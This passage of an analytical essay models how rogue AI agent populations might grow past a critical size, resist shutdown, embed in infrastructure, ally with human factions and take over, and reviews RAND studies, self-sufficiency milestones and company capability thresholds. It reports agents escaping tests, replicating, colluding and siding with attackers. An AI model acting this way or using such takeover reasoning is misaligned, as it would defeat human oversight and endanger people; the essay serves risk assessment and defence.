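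Teams can also fail because their members cooperate badly. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together did worse than one alone. *More Capable, Less Cooperative* tested eight models that were told to maximise their group's revenue and could help one another without any penalty. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it. Small rewards for sharing improved their cooperation.

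These models are now old, and the agents in July shared their discoveries freely. OpenAI had trained most of them with an emphasis on collaboration, so willingness to share may depend more on training than on general ability.

### Larger groups with more computing power

A team of agents can outperform a single agent when the team can use more resources. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) compares GPT-5.6 Sol working alone with a team of four agents. The team raised the score from 71.2% to 74.3% on SEC-Bench Pro, which tests whether agents can write working exploits for known software flaws. Scores also rose from 90.4% to 92.2% on a web research benchmark and from 88.8% to 91.9% on command-line tasks.

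All three single-agent scores are far above 45%, so the threshold that Kim and colleagues found does not seem to apply when teams have a bigger budget. There was little room to improve, so gains of two or three points eliminated between 11% and 28% of the failures. *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu et al., 2026) also found that coordinated teams beat a single agent at exploiting software flaws, according to *Ecology of AI Agents*.

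*Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested much larger groups at Microsoft Research. Each group of GPT-5.6 Sol agents had six hours to rebuild a large program from scratch without internet access. No agent was in charge. The agents announced which parts they were taking, recorded useful findings where all of them could read them, and merged their finished work into a shared copy.

On the five hardest programs in the benchmark, the rebuilt versions passed an average of 19.3% of tests with one agent, 20.7% with 8, 26.5% with 32 and 28.8% with 128. The researchers tried 1,024 agents on one of these programs, a document converter called pandoc. Its rebuilt versions passed 33.9% of tests with one agent, 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024. Going from one agent to 128 added 17 percentage points, while adding another 896 agents raised the score by only 4.2.

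Larger groups were also faster. With 128 agents, the rebuilt pandoc passed 30% of its tests within half an hour, a level a single agent had not reached after two hours. Some of the improvement in the final scores may be due to speed, since a single agent with a week might have caught up. In a takeover, speed could be valuable in itself, because agents that finish sooner give defenders less time to respond.

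Zhan and colleagues report that the agents' organisation became more elaborate as the groups grew. Several of the 1,024 agents specialised in merging other agents' work, and agents with the same expertise could take over when one failed. A rogue group organised like this might survive the loss of its coordinators better than the agents in July did. However, the researchers had supplied the shared tools and told every agent how to claim and merge work. Anthropic's swarms of 10 to 80 agents, which also had to build a program, produced only bad games.

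In September 2026, OpenAI ran an even larger group of about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations that describe how fluids flow. The agents reached an answer after about 88 hours. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the result as massive but somewhat controversial.

Willison quotes OpenAI's figures, which show that the agents working on this problem sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. They wrote about 48,000 tokens, the length of a short novel, for every message they sent. At GPT-6 Astra's public price, which Willison uses for a similar estimate, the output would have cost $6.5 million.

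The run shows that 10,000 agents can work on one problem for days, but not that a hundred would have failed. Mathematics also suits large groups unusually well, because a wrong idea wastes only computing time and the agents can check a proof before anyone relies on it. A group of hackers would set off more alarms the more attempts it made, and any one alarm could end the plan.

### A model of growing populations

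In all these experiments, people decided how many agents to run. Agents that could obtain machines might increase their own number, and a larger group might be better at obtaining machines. Ecologists have studied a similar effect in animals. In 1932, Warder Allee and Edith Bowen found that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. If animals benefit enough from living in a group, their species has a critical population size, below which it dies out and above which it grows.

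*Ecology of AI Agents*, by Erin Crawley and Hidenori Tanaka, applies this idea to AI. An agent counts as a member of the population only if it is running and can help add others. A copied file of weights does not count, and neither does a hijacked computer with no agent on it. New members can be copies, different models, or existing agents that join, as many did in July.

Suppose first that the agents work separately. In each round, every agent makes one attempt to add members. The attempt succeeds with probability q, and a success adds κ agents on average. Meanwhile, a share μ of the population drops out because defenders shut agents down, or because agents lose access or run out of money. If N is the number of agents and τ is the length of a round, the population changes at the rate

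τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

The population grows only if q, the agents' success rate per round, is greater than μ/κ, where μ is the share of agents lost each round and κ is the number added per success. For example, if a fifth of the population drops out each round and each success adds one agent, q must exceed 20%. If q is only 10%, a population of 100 adds 10 agents and loses 20, while a population of 10,000 adds 1,000 and loses 2,000. Both shrink by a tenth, so starting with more agents doesn't stop the decline.

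Now suppose that all the agents work on one joint attempt, which succeeds with probability p(N). A success lets each of them add κ others, so the equation becomes

τ dN/dt = N(κp(N) − μ)

The population grows if p(N) is greater than μ/κ, which Crawley and Tanaka call p_crit. Because p(N) now depends on the number of agents, a population too small to grow might grow if it were larger.

To estimate how p(N) rises, Crawley and Tanaka treat the attempt as a search with many possible paths, like a maze. The calculation has three steps:

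1. Each junction offers B passages on average, so searching one junction deeper takes about B times as much work.
2. Each extra bit of depth solves the same fraction of the cases that remain unsolved. If a tested group succeeds with probability p_ref, then searching x junctions deeper reduces the chance of failure to (1 − p_ref)e^(−ρx), where ρ measures how much depth helps.
3. The amount of useful work is proportional to the number of agents. If the tested group had N_ref members, a group of N can search x = ln(N/N_ref)/ln B junctions deeper.

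Putting these together gives

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref)(N/N_ref)^(−β), where β = ρ/ln B

The "collaboration gain", β, measures how much extra agents help. Doubling the number of agents multiplies the chance of failure by 2^(−β). If β is 0.035, doubling eliminates only about 2.4% of failures.

The critical population size is the value of N at which p(N) equals p_crit:

N_crit = N_ref × ((1 − p_ref)/(1 − p_crit))^(1/β)

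In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a laboratory tests groups of up to 16 agents, and the largest group succeeds 10% of the time. The population needs a success rate of 20% to grow, and β is 0.035. The critical size is then 16 × (0.90/0.80)^(1/0.035), or about 463 agents. The laboratory would correctly conclude that its 16 agents could not sustain themselves, even though 500 agents running on the same model could.

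Growth just above the critical size would be slow. If a success adds one agent per member and a fifth of the population drops out each round, 1,000 agents would succeed about 22% of the time and grow by about 2% per round. They would need more than 20 rounds to double, so if a round lasted a day, defenders would have about three weeks to notice and respond before then.

### How far the critical size can move

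The success rates in the example are invented, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the 1,200 agents in July were past a threshold of 463. Changing one number at a time shows how sensitive the answer is:

| Change to the example | Critical population size |
|---|---|
| None | 463 |
| Smaller gain from collaboration (β = 0.025) | about 1,780 |
| Larger gain from collaboration (β = 0.069) | about 88 |
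| Better agents (p_ref = 0.15) | about 90 |
| Higher success rate needed for growth (p_crit = 0.30) | about 21,000 |

The two values of β in the table are the lowest and highest that Crawley and Tanaka obtained from OpenAI's results on SEC-Bench Pro. OpenAI had tested 1, 4 and 16 agents at five settings for how long the model reasons, so each estimate of β rests on three data points. Many other curves could fit those points closely but predict very different results for 1,000 agents. Crawley and Tanaka call the exercise a consistency check.

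SEC-Bench Pro also doesn't test whether agents can set up another working agent. On the web research benchmark, the estimates of β were much higher, between 0.113 and 0.328. Those values would imply a critical size between 23 and 45 agents, above the 16 that the laboratory had tested.

The last row of the table is encouraging for defenders. Raising p_crit from 0.20 to 0.30, which could mean shutting down 30% of the agents each round instead of 20%, makes the critical size about 45 times larger. But a small improvement in the agents makes it much smaller. Slight changes in either probability have such large effects because β is small, which makes the exponent 1/β large (about 29 in the example).

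The Agensh experiment gives a rough check on whether β stays constant as groups grow. Treating the share of tests that the rebuilt pandoc passed as a success probability gives a β of about 0.061 between 1 and 128 agents, but only 0.042 between 128 and 1,024. The experiment covered a single program and measured passed tests rather than completed break-ins, but it suggests that projections from small groups could overestimate what large ones can do.

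Crawley and Tanaka consider several ways in which extra agents might contribute less:

- If the useful work grows more slowly than the population, for instance because agents duplicate each other's searches, the critical size rises. In their illustration, it goes from 463 to about 1,714.
- If a bottleneck limits the group's useful work, such as a single agent that checks everyone's results, the critical size rises to about 550 in their illustration. But if β is below about 0.026, no population can grow, however large it is. The lowest estimate from SEC-Bench Pro falls just below that level.
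- If congestion makes very large groups less productive than medium-sized ones, there is an upper limit as well. In their illustration, populations grow only between about 761 and 2,610 agents.

The upper limit applies only if the agents can't avoid the congestion. They could avoid it by leaving some agents idle or by splitting into separate groups. OpenAI divided its agents into groups when it attempted mathematical problems.

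### What the model leaves out

In the model, each joint success adds new agents in proportion to the population's current size. This makes sense if, for example, the agents discover a flaw that lets each of them take over another machine, but less so if the reward is a single stolen server. If each success instead added a fixed 100 agents, and a fifth of the population dropped out each round, even a group that always succeeded would stop growing at 500 agents (100/0.2).

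The model also sets no limit on the supply of machines, passwords and recruits. Suitable machines would probably become scarce first. Crawley and Tanaka note that one could let κ fall as the population grows, but they keep it fixed in their main results.

In the model, defenders remove the same share of agents whether there are 20 or 20,000. In practice, a large population should be easier to notice. The 1,000 agents in the earlier example succeed only 22% of the time, so their population would begin to shrink if its size led defenders to remove 23% of them each round instead of 20%.

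A large population could also overwhelm defenders. Suppose defenders can remove at most 100 agents per round, and agents working separately increase their number by 10% per round before losses. Any population above 1,000 would then grow, because it would gain more than 100 agents each round. So there would be a critical population size even without collaboration.

Finally, the equation describes the average population, which can be very different from a typical one. With the same numbers as before, a population exactly at the critical size multiplies by 1.8 after a successful round and by 0.8 after a failed one. In ten rounds it would typically have two successes and eight failures, leaving it at 54% of its original size (1.8² × 0.8⁸). The average stays level only because a few lucky populations grow enormously. The difference between average and typical matters less if each success adds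 few agents and few drop out per round. Otherwise, many populations above the critical size would still die out.

Given these problems, the model can't predict how many agents would be dangerous, but it shows that a critical size could exist and that testing a small group could miss it.

### Testing growing populations

Crawley and Tanaka propose that developers measure these quantities through "ecological red teaming". Developers would test how often groups of different sizes succeed at hacking or at getting their weights out, how many new agents each success could support, and how quickly people shut down unauthorised agents. They would also use "population pacing", increasing the number of agents gradually and keeping deployments below the estimated critical size. They would have to repeat the estimate for every new generation of models, because better agents lower the critical size.

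According to Crawley and Tanaka, OpenAI has published results on cybersecurity-related tasks only for groups of up to 16 agents, but it ran about 10,000 at once on the Navier–Stokes problem. Even a test with a few hundred agents would therefore be informative.

It would also require many runs. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, increasing a group from 16 to 64 agents raises its success rate only from 10% to about 14%. A developer would need roughly 900 runs at each size to have a good chance of detecting that difference, and many more to estimate β precisely. Counting how many steps of an attack the agents complete, as AISI does on its cyber ranges, would give more information per run than counting only full successes.

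Large tests are themselves risky. The July attack began in a test. Crawley and Tanaka call for controlled environments, but a developer would have to be confident that its controls could contain a larger population of agents than any it had tested. Starting small would help, provided that staff stopped the test at the first sign of trouble.

Population pacing also requires someone who can limit the number of agents, as a company can on its own servers. Reid and colleagues contrast systems that one organisation governs with open environments, where agents from many sources interact on public infrastructure without a central authority. Nobody could enforce a population limit in open environments, especially for open-weight models.

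## From control of computers to control of a society

Agents that controlled a million computers would not govern anyone, and they would still depend on people. Technicians replace broken servers, engineers keep power stations running, and chip factories need thousands of specialists. People could refuse to do this work, disconnect the agents' machines, or send police or soldiers to the buildings that house them.

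### What people could switch off

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) states that an AI system operating outside human control at a global scale would need data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. People could cut off any of these, but some shutdowns would do far more harm than others. The mildest responses it describes affect at most one data centre. Stronger ones shut down whole groups of data centres or parts of the network. The most severe is an emergency shutdown of power and production, which would probably disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people.

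Agents scattered across many ordinary machines would be harder to stop than agents in one building, because a government might close one data centre on a suspicion but would want to be almost certain before turning off a country's electricity. But ordinary machines are also weak, as the fleet of TV boxes showed, so a rogue group would find it difficult to have a lot of computing power and also be hard to switch off.

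People would also have to agree on when to act. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds that AI companies' published safety frameworks have no consistent approach to escalation. Gruetzemacher warns that after a shutdown, agents could start running again once people restored the power or the network, so defenders would first have to find the remaining copies.

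Some researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, are pessimistic about stopping agents that have already spread around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers three measures the United States might take quickly and alone. It could try to damage electronics with electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space, shut down the internet, or release other AI software to fight the rogue AI. Vermeer expects none of these to be reliable. For example, buildings would shield many computers from the pulses, and other countries might mistake the explosions for a nuclear attack.

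In a RAND exercise, people playing senior US officials had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue agents. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had spread so far. Participants also wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI, so agents might gain time if nobody knew who was responsible.

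Both results apply more to a late stage of a takeover than to its beginning. Vermeer assumes an AI that can survive without human maintainers, and he deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to data centres. The exercise also started with agents that had already spread widely, and whether agents could get that far is a harder question.

### RAND's analysis of extinction

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Vermeer and two RAND colleagues, examines the most extreme outcome. The team hypothesized that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove this. They studied whether an AI could use nuclear war, disease or climate change to kill everyone, without assessing whether it would try.

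Vermeer summarises the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team concluded that causing extinction would be very hard, though not completely impossible. They expected some people to survive even a full nuclear war, but they could not rule out extinction by the other two routes. None of the scenarios could happen by accident. The AI would need to:

- have extinction as an objective;
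- control the physical systems that create the threat;
- persuade people to help, and hide its actions for long enough to succeed;
- keep going without people, because it would still have work to do after society began to collapse.

The team thought an AI that lacked any one of these would fail. They did not estimate how likely an AI is to have all four, partly because they doubted that such estimates help policymakers.

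Causing extinction requires more than taking over. Vermeer notes that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species, so an AI that left that many alive would have failed to cause extinction, even if no government remained to oppose it. A takeover doesn't require the AI to want anyone dead or, if people keep working, to manage without them. That removes two of the four requirements for extinction, so we can't infer how hard a takeover would be from RAND's view that extinction would be "very hard" to cause.

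Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* objects that an AI which had permanently taken control could take as long as it needed to kill everyone. This is a good reason not to rely on extinction being difficult, but the argument assumes that the AI has already taken control, which is the step in dispute here.

### How much would continue without people

In January 2026, METR's Ajeya Cotra proposed a test of how much AI still needs humans. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would need robots to maintain its power stations and data centres, and eventually to mine quartz, make chips and build new plants.

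In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three milestones on the way. Let Y be an industry's output when people and machines work together, Y_M its output if the people disappeared, and Y_P its output if the machines disappeared. The milestones are:

- adequacy, when the machines can produce something by themselves (Y_M > 0);
- parity, when losing the people would do less damage than losing the machines (Y_M > Y_P);
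- supremacy, when output would rise if the people left (Y_M > Y).

Farming has not reached adequacy. Yields would probably fall by well over 90% without machinery, but they would fall by 100% without people, because tractors need people to operate them. Chess has reached supremacy, since a human partner only slows a computer down.

Cotra thinks AI research is very close to adequacy. She thinks agents would probably get stuck within weeks if they replaced every human researcher today, but she expects that to change in the next couple of years. She expects parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year. AI production, which includes chips, factories and power plants, would take longer because machines would have to master a huge range of physical work.

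Adequacy would be an important milestone, but agents that reached it could still depend heavily on people to sustain a large population. Suppose a fifth of the agents' chips failed each year, a rate invented for illustration. Without replacements, 100,000 chips would dwindle to about 11,000 in ten years (100,000 × 0.8^10). An automated factory that made 2,000 chips a year would count as adequate, but it could sustain only 10,000 chips (2,000/0.2). In practice, the agents would probably run out of electricity long before they ran out of chips.

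### Robots, factories and time

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten. The technology journalist Timothy B. Lee puts the chance of one within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, with a 10–20% chance that it never happens. They debate their reasons in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*

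Cotra and Lee agree that today's humanoid robots are not very useful. Cotra suspects that the main problem is their brains, which better AI could fix. Lee thinks their bodies are a serious problem too, because their hands lack a human's touch and precision, and a robot that needs weekly repairs is too expensive to use. He compares them with the delivery robots he saw at a university six years earlier, which already worked well but still aren't everywhere. Even after somebody builds a humanoid robot that can do everything a person can, he expects it to take 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or more that are cheap and easy to repair.

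That estimate is consistent with quite fast growth. If manufacturers made 10,000 robots this year and doubled production every year, they would have made a million after 7 years, 10 million after 10 years and 100 million after 14. If each robot lasted only a year, about half of those made would still be in use.

Agents might instead hijack existing robots. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues at RAND, 2025) points out that millions of robots are in use, including drones and self-driving cars, and that many could share one security flaw. Agents could do serious damage with them, but today's robots would be much less useful for self-sufficiency. A self-driving car can't repair a power station, for example. The paper recommends favouring specialised robots over general-purpose ones, which would help to prevent agents from becoming self-sufficient by hijacking robots.

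Lee also thinks the agents would lack knowledge that nobody has written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, he says, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra answers that companies will want to train AI on this knowledge because it would be profitable, and that more capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Her point about profit seems stronger for chip factories than for the many smaller industries that supply them, where automation would be less profitable.

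Agents might find a shortcut from controlling computers to controlling a society. Cotra thinks very intelligent systems could develop microscopic machines that copy themselves, and *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) describes machines gradually building their own industry in space. Both ideas are speculative, and both would have to start in human laboratories or on human rockets.

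Nobody knows how many people AI needs today. Cotra guesses tens of millions, and Lee agrees. Cotra wants researchers to map the whole supply chain and track the number as it falls, because if AI needed only a few thousand people, agents attempting a takeover could rely on a small group of willing or coerced helpers. Lee doubts that the number will fall so low before robots can do nearly everything, since somebody has to be at each mine and up each telephone pole to do the 1% of the work that machines can't.

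As the number falls, people lose bargaining power. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which an AI gains less from trading with humans as it depends on them less. In this model, human leverage is enough only while the AI's dependence on people and the cost of a conflict together exceed the share of resources that people need. Control over chips would therefore protect people while agents needed human-made chips, but not necessarily afterwards.

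### Taking control while people still do the work

Dictators rely on other people to grow food and repair power stations. Cotra considers it plausible that AI systems could likewise take over and keep control while people still did essential physical work. The systems might do this by using power that institutions had already given them, threatening people, or joining forces with a human faction.

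To rule by threats, agents would need a threat that people believed and could not remove, and a way to check that people obeyed. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* imagines an AI that kills 1% of the world's population and frightens the rest into submission. This would be hard to prevent because there are many ways to cause harm on that scale. But the agents would have to spare whatever they depended on, since destroying the power grid would shut them down too. People who expected to die anyway would have little reason to obey.

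The agents would have difficulty checking whether millions of workers were obeying them. If they needed 10 million people and one in a thousand was secretly working against them, they would face 10,000 saboteurs. A technician in a chip factory could choose a slightly wrong setting and blame the machine, and the agents might not know enough to tell that it was deliberate. Threats would work better once the agents needed few people and understood the jobs those people did.

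Agents would not have to threaten anyone if institutions had already handed them important decisions. Gruetzemacher calls this passive loss of control "slow capture". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation could keep the legal right and the physical ability to switch off its AI, but still find it very hard to do so because it had no workable alternative.

Suppose a government receives a warning about the AI agents that run its banks. Ignoring a true warning would cost $1 trillion, while switching the agents off would cost $10 billion. A government that compares only expected costs should switch them off if the chance that the warning is true exceeds 1%. If the banks become so dependent on the agents that a shutdown would cost $200 billion, the chance has to exceed 20%, which makes the agents much safer from shutdown even though they are no more capable than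 before.

Agents might encourage this dependence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who expects savvy agents to embed themselves in power grids and financial systems so that people can't easily deactivate them. People might need little encouragement. In one scenario in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), they let AI-run facilities make more and more decisions until those decisions cover essentially all human goals.

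Even if people depended on the agents, a takeover would also require the agents to use their position against people's wishes. Agents in different institutions would probably have to act together, because an agent that manages a bank's loans cannot command an army. The plan could fail if the institutions used different systems with incompatible aims, or if people could still do without the agents. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends keeping independent backup systems, maintaining staff skills, and practising the switch to manual control. These precautions would make a shutdown less disruptive, so the government in the example could act on weaker evidence.

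Agents might also ally with people who want power, such as officers planning a coup. The agents could offer hacking, planning or surveillance, while the humans supplied soldiers, buildings and a claim to legitimacy. *Liberty by Design* argues that institutions often avoid illegal actions because their employees might refuse to take part, and that automation would remove this safeguard. Coup leaders with obedient AI systems would have to win over fewer soldiers and clerks.

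Allying with humans who already have influence over a society could be the easiest way for agents to gain it themselves. But if the humans stayed in charge, the result would be a human seizure of power with AI as a tool. For it to become an AI takeover, the agents would later have to displace their allies or make them powerless. The allies would know where the agents' machines were and might expect a betrayal. They could also quarrel, confess or lose to a rival faction. The persuasion experiments did not test lasting cooperation, so they provide little evidence about how such an alliance would develop.

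### How strong the defenders are

The success of each of these routes depends on who opposes the agents. A group that could take over a country with no cyber defences might fail against one whose own AI systems monitor its networks. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* therefore sets a relative threshold. It proposes watching for "strategically superhuman" agents, which are better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world, including predicting what people will do, building coalitions, and acquiring resources over years.

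Readers of that post objected that the threshold would keep rising as better AI tools improved people's own strategy, so agents might never cross it, however capable they became. The author accepted this in principle but doubted that people could stay ahead for long, since AI systems could adopt most of the same improvements. Another reader pointed out that a brilliant strategist running on a laptop with no money is not much of a threat. The author agreed and counts resources as part of strategic ability.

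Economists often describe contests with a simple formula that captures the idea. If A is the attackers' strength and D the defenders', the attackers win with probability

A / (A + D)

If both sides become ten times stronger, the attacker's probability of success stays the same. An attacker's absolute ability is therefore a poor guide to the outcome unless one also knows how strong the defenders are. AISI's cyber ranges, for example, tested attackers on networks that nobody was actively defending.

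Defenders can also improve their chances without building better AI. Gruetzemacher suggests switches that let people physically shut down energy infrastructure, and hardware that requires human authorisation. He argues that these measures would raise the level of ability needed for a takeover and might deter agents from attempting one.

Some requirements would remain even if nobody resisted the agents. For example, agents that can't maintain a power station would need people to do it.

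The relative view is reassuring only if the defending AI systems stay on the human side. They might share the attackers' faults, especially if they are copies of the same model, or they might join the attackers. Suppose the attackers have a strength of 1 and the defenders a strength of 9, of which 8 comes from AI systems. The attackers' chance of winning then depends on what those systems do:

| Share of defending AI systems that fail or change sides | Attackers' chance if they only fail | Attackers' chance if they join the attackers |
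|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| One quarter | 13% | 30% |
| Half | 17% | 50% |
| All | 50% | 90% |

The strengths are invented, but AI systems that defect do far more damage than ones that fail, because defection weakens one side and strengthens the other. A country that relied on AI for most of its defence could be very safe or very exposed, depending on how loyal the systems were.

The events of 2026 give some support to both views. There is no evidence that any agent reported the July attack on Hugging Face, and GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the attackers' viewpoint when METR used it to read their transcripts. But another Claude model helped the student who stopped a Mythos 5 agent from infecting a software project, although that model was checking code for a user and had not been invited to join anything.

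Giving defensive AI systems more power would also increase the harm they could do. Vermeer warns that AI software released to fight a rogue AI might escape control, and Gruetzemacher thinks such software would probably need to be as unconstrained as its target.

Defenders could use models from several developers, so that one fault would not disable them all. If three monitors each miss 10% of attacks and their mistakes are independent, only 0.1% of attacks (0.1³) get past all three. If they all miss the same attacks, the figure is still 10%. Different companies train their models on much of the same text, often with similar methods, so the true figure is probably in between.

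## How capability thresholds are set, and how uncertain they are

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which somebody judges that a given harm is possible, or at which a developer has to add a safeguard. Developers should add safeguards well before the harm is possible, just as engineers set a bridge's weight limit far below the load that would break it. Engineers can calculate that load, but nobody knows how much ability a takeover would require, so AI companies have had to pick thresholds without knowing. Researchers have tried to estimate the required ability by testing the steps of a scenario one at a time, asking forecasters, and multiplying probabilities.

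### Testing a scenario step by step

Most tests of dangerous abilities start with a scenario in which some harm happens. Researchers list the steps, decide what ability each step needs, and write tasks that test it. AISI's RepliBench does this for replication, with 86 tasks.

Tests like these are better at showing that a model is safe than that it is dangerous. If an agent can't rent a server and has no workaround, a scenario that depends on rented servers fails, however good the agent is at everything else. An agent that passes every task might still fail in reality because the researchers left out a step or it can't do all the steps in a row.

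Under an earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy, the company could show that a model was unable to automate AI research just by showing that it could not yet do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Anthropic also saw the ability to do these tasks as an important checkpoint for replication.

The shortcut made sense while models failed the tasks, but a model that passes them might be just above the level they test or far above it. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours. In February, Anthropic (2026) judged that this model had not crossed the threshold for AI research, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than the company would like.

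*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that testers should measure how a model changes a person's path to causing harm. It compares the path to a ladder on which the person already has some rungs and AI adds others. The rungs still missing protect everyone else. This approach suits misuse by people, who may already have money, a building and a legal identity. Rogue agents would start with few of these resources, so a test score that is alarming when a criminal gang uses the model may be less alarming for agents acting without human help.

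### TakeOverBench

The website TakeOverBench, which Existential Risk Observatory and PauseAI launched in January 2026, applies this method to takeover. PauseAI campaigns for a temporary halt to training the most powerful models, so it has an interest in alarming results, but the project is open source and its creators are frank about its gaps.

TakeOverBench starts from the nine dangerous capabilities of Shevlane and colleagues. Its creators looked through dozens of public benchmarks and matched the best ones to those capabilities. They then wrote four takeover scenarios and listed the abilities each would need:

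- A takeover with weapons of mass destruction needs seven abilities, including hacking and self-proliferation.
- A takeover through persuasion and manipulation needs six.
- A takeover through self-improvement needs only one, AI development.
- A takeover by AI systems that hold powerful positions and collude needs three: long-horizon planning, situational awareness and political strategy.

The self-improvement list is presumably short because the AI would develop the other abilities itself. The collusion list leaves out hacking and replication, which makes sense if institutions have already given the AI systems their positions. But it also leaves out the ability to collude. The agents would have to find willing partners and trust them, and Anthropic's experiments showed that models differ greatly in how well they do this.

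*Releasing TakeOverBench.com*, the post that announced the TakeOverBench site, says that nobody knows exactly where the red lines are, and that it is not always clear how to measure them with benchmarks. The site's *AIs at powerful positions take over by colluding* goes further than the evidence allows when it claims that scenarios like the one it describes become possible once AI systems have the listed capabilities.

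A model's score for long-horizon planning on the site depends heavily on the threshold its creators choose. At first, a model scored 100% if it had a 50% time horizon of 8 hours. Thomas Kwa of METR objected in the comments that METR did not consider 8 hours enough for a takeover and used 40 hours as its working lower bound. One of the site's creators agreed that 8 hours was somewhat arbitrary, and the site switched to 40 hours a week after its launch.

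A model with a 12-hour horizon would have scored 150% on the old scale but 30% on the new one. If horizons double every four months, a model would reach a mark five times higher about nine months later (log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 doublings).

Kwa later called the 40-hour figure an initial guess at a warning threshold for rogue replication. He did not know the exact reasoning behind it, but pointed out that people can hardly start a viable company with a plan that takes only a week of work. Agents that managed something similar with a 40-hour horizon, while constantly evading detection, would need to make up for weaknesses such as handling adversaries and other agents poorly. METR also warned in May that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so nobody could then say with confidence whether a model had reached 40 hours.

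TakeOverBench shows which abilities are improving and which tests are out of date. When it launched, for example, nobody had run RepliBench on new models for almost a year. TakeOverBench's creators chose the level that counts as 100%, so a score of 50% does not mean that a model is halfway to a takeover.

### What company frameworks cover

AI companies publish frameworks that state which abilities they track and what they will do when a model reaches a threshold. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that High models could worsen existing routes to severe harm, while Critical ones could open new routes. OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development.

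Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and one concerns automated research. The fourth, which is the most relevant to takeover, covers "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". A system reaches this threshold if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has a moderate capacity to act autonomously and covertly. It must also plausibly be able to carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Because the threshold depends on access as well as ability, a company could cross it by giving an existing model more permissions.

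Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) similarly describes a level at which a model understands its situation well enough, and is stealthy enough, that the company could not rule out the model undermining human control.

| Ability | OpenAI (April 2025) | Anthropic (July 2026) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | High and Critical levels | No threshold | A level for help with high-impact attacks |
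| Replication | Under research, no threshold | No threshold | No threshold |
| Acting autonomously against people's wishes | Under research, no threshold | Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | Levels for situational awareness and stealth |
| AI research | High and Critical levels | Automated research | Levels for speeding it up and automating it |
| Persuasion | Outside the framework | No threshold | A level for harmful manipulation |
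| Groups of agents | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

A company can monitor an ability without setting a threshold for it. Anthropic, for instance, tests its models' hacking ability and investigates incidents. But when a company sets a threshold, it specifies in advance what level of ability requires a response, which makes it harder to decide afterwards that the result was acceptable.

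### Why replication lost its threshold

All three companies used to treat replication as more important. The first version of Google DeepMind's framework, from 2024, had a level for models that could acquire resources and use them to run additional copies of themselves. Air and colleagues describe the changes at Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's first policy made replication a trigger for its stronger "ASL-3" safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic reduced it to a checkpoint that would prompt further tests, and it removed replication from the thresholds when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. OpenAI moved replication from its tracked categories to its research categories in April 2025, so it no longer holds up releases.

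Anthropic explains in its changelog that it originally wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, but later concluded that replication at the levels it had first considered did not require ASL-3 safeguards. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI's research categories cover risks that people understand poorly or can't yet test well.

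These reasons are weaker now than when OpenAI made its decision. Palisade's later experiment had a clear measure of success, so it is harder to argue that nobody can test for replication.

There is still a reasonable case against a separate threshold for self-replication. The harm a copy can do depends on its other abilities, and a model small enough to spread between TV boxes is a minor threat compared with a frontier model that escapes. A better threshold might combine replication with other abilities, for instance by testing whether a model can get its own weights out and then survive attempts to remove it.

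### Drawing the line for hacking

People can disagree about a threshold even when they know what a model did, as they have with OpenAI's Critical level for hacking. After the July attack on Hugging Face, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed out that the model had exploited an unknown flaw, escaped and attacked another company. He said that if this did not count as Critical, OpenAI had to explain how the threshold worked. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) also quotes the view that the level might require a more severe flaw, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of a computer's operating system.

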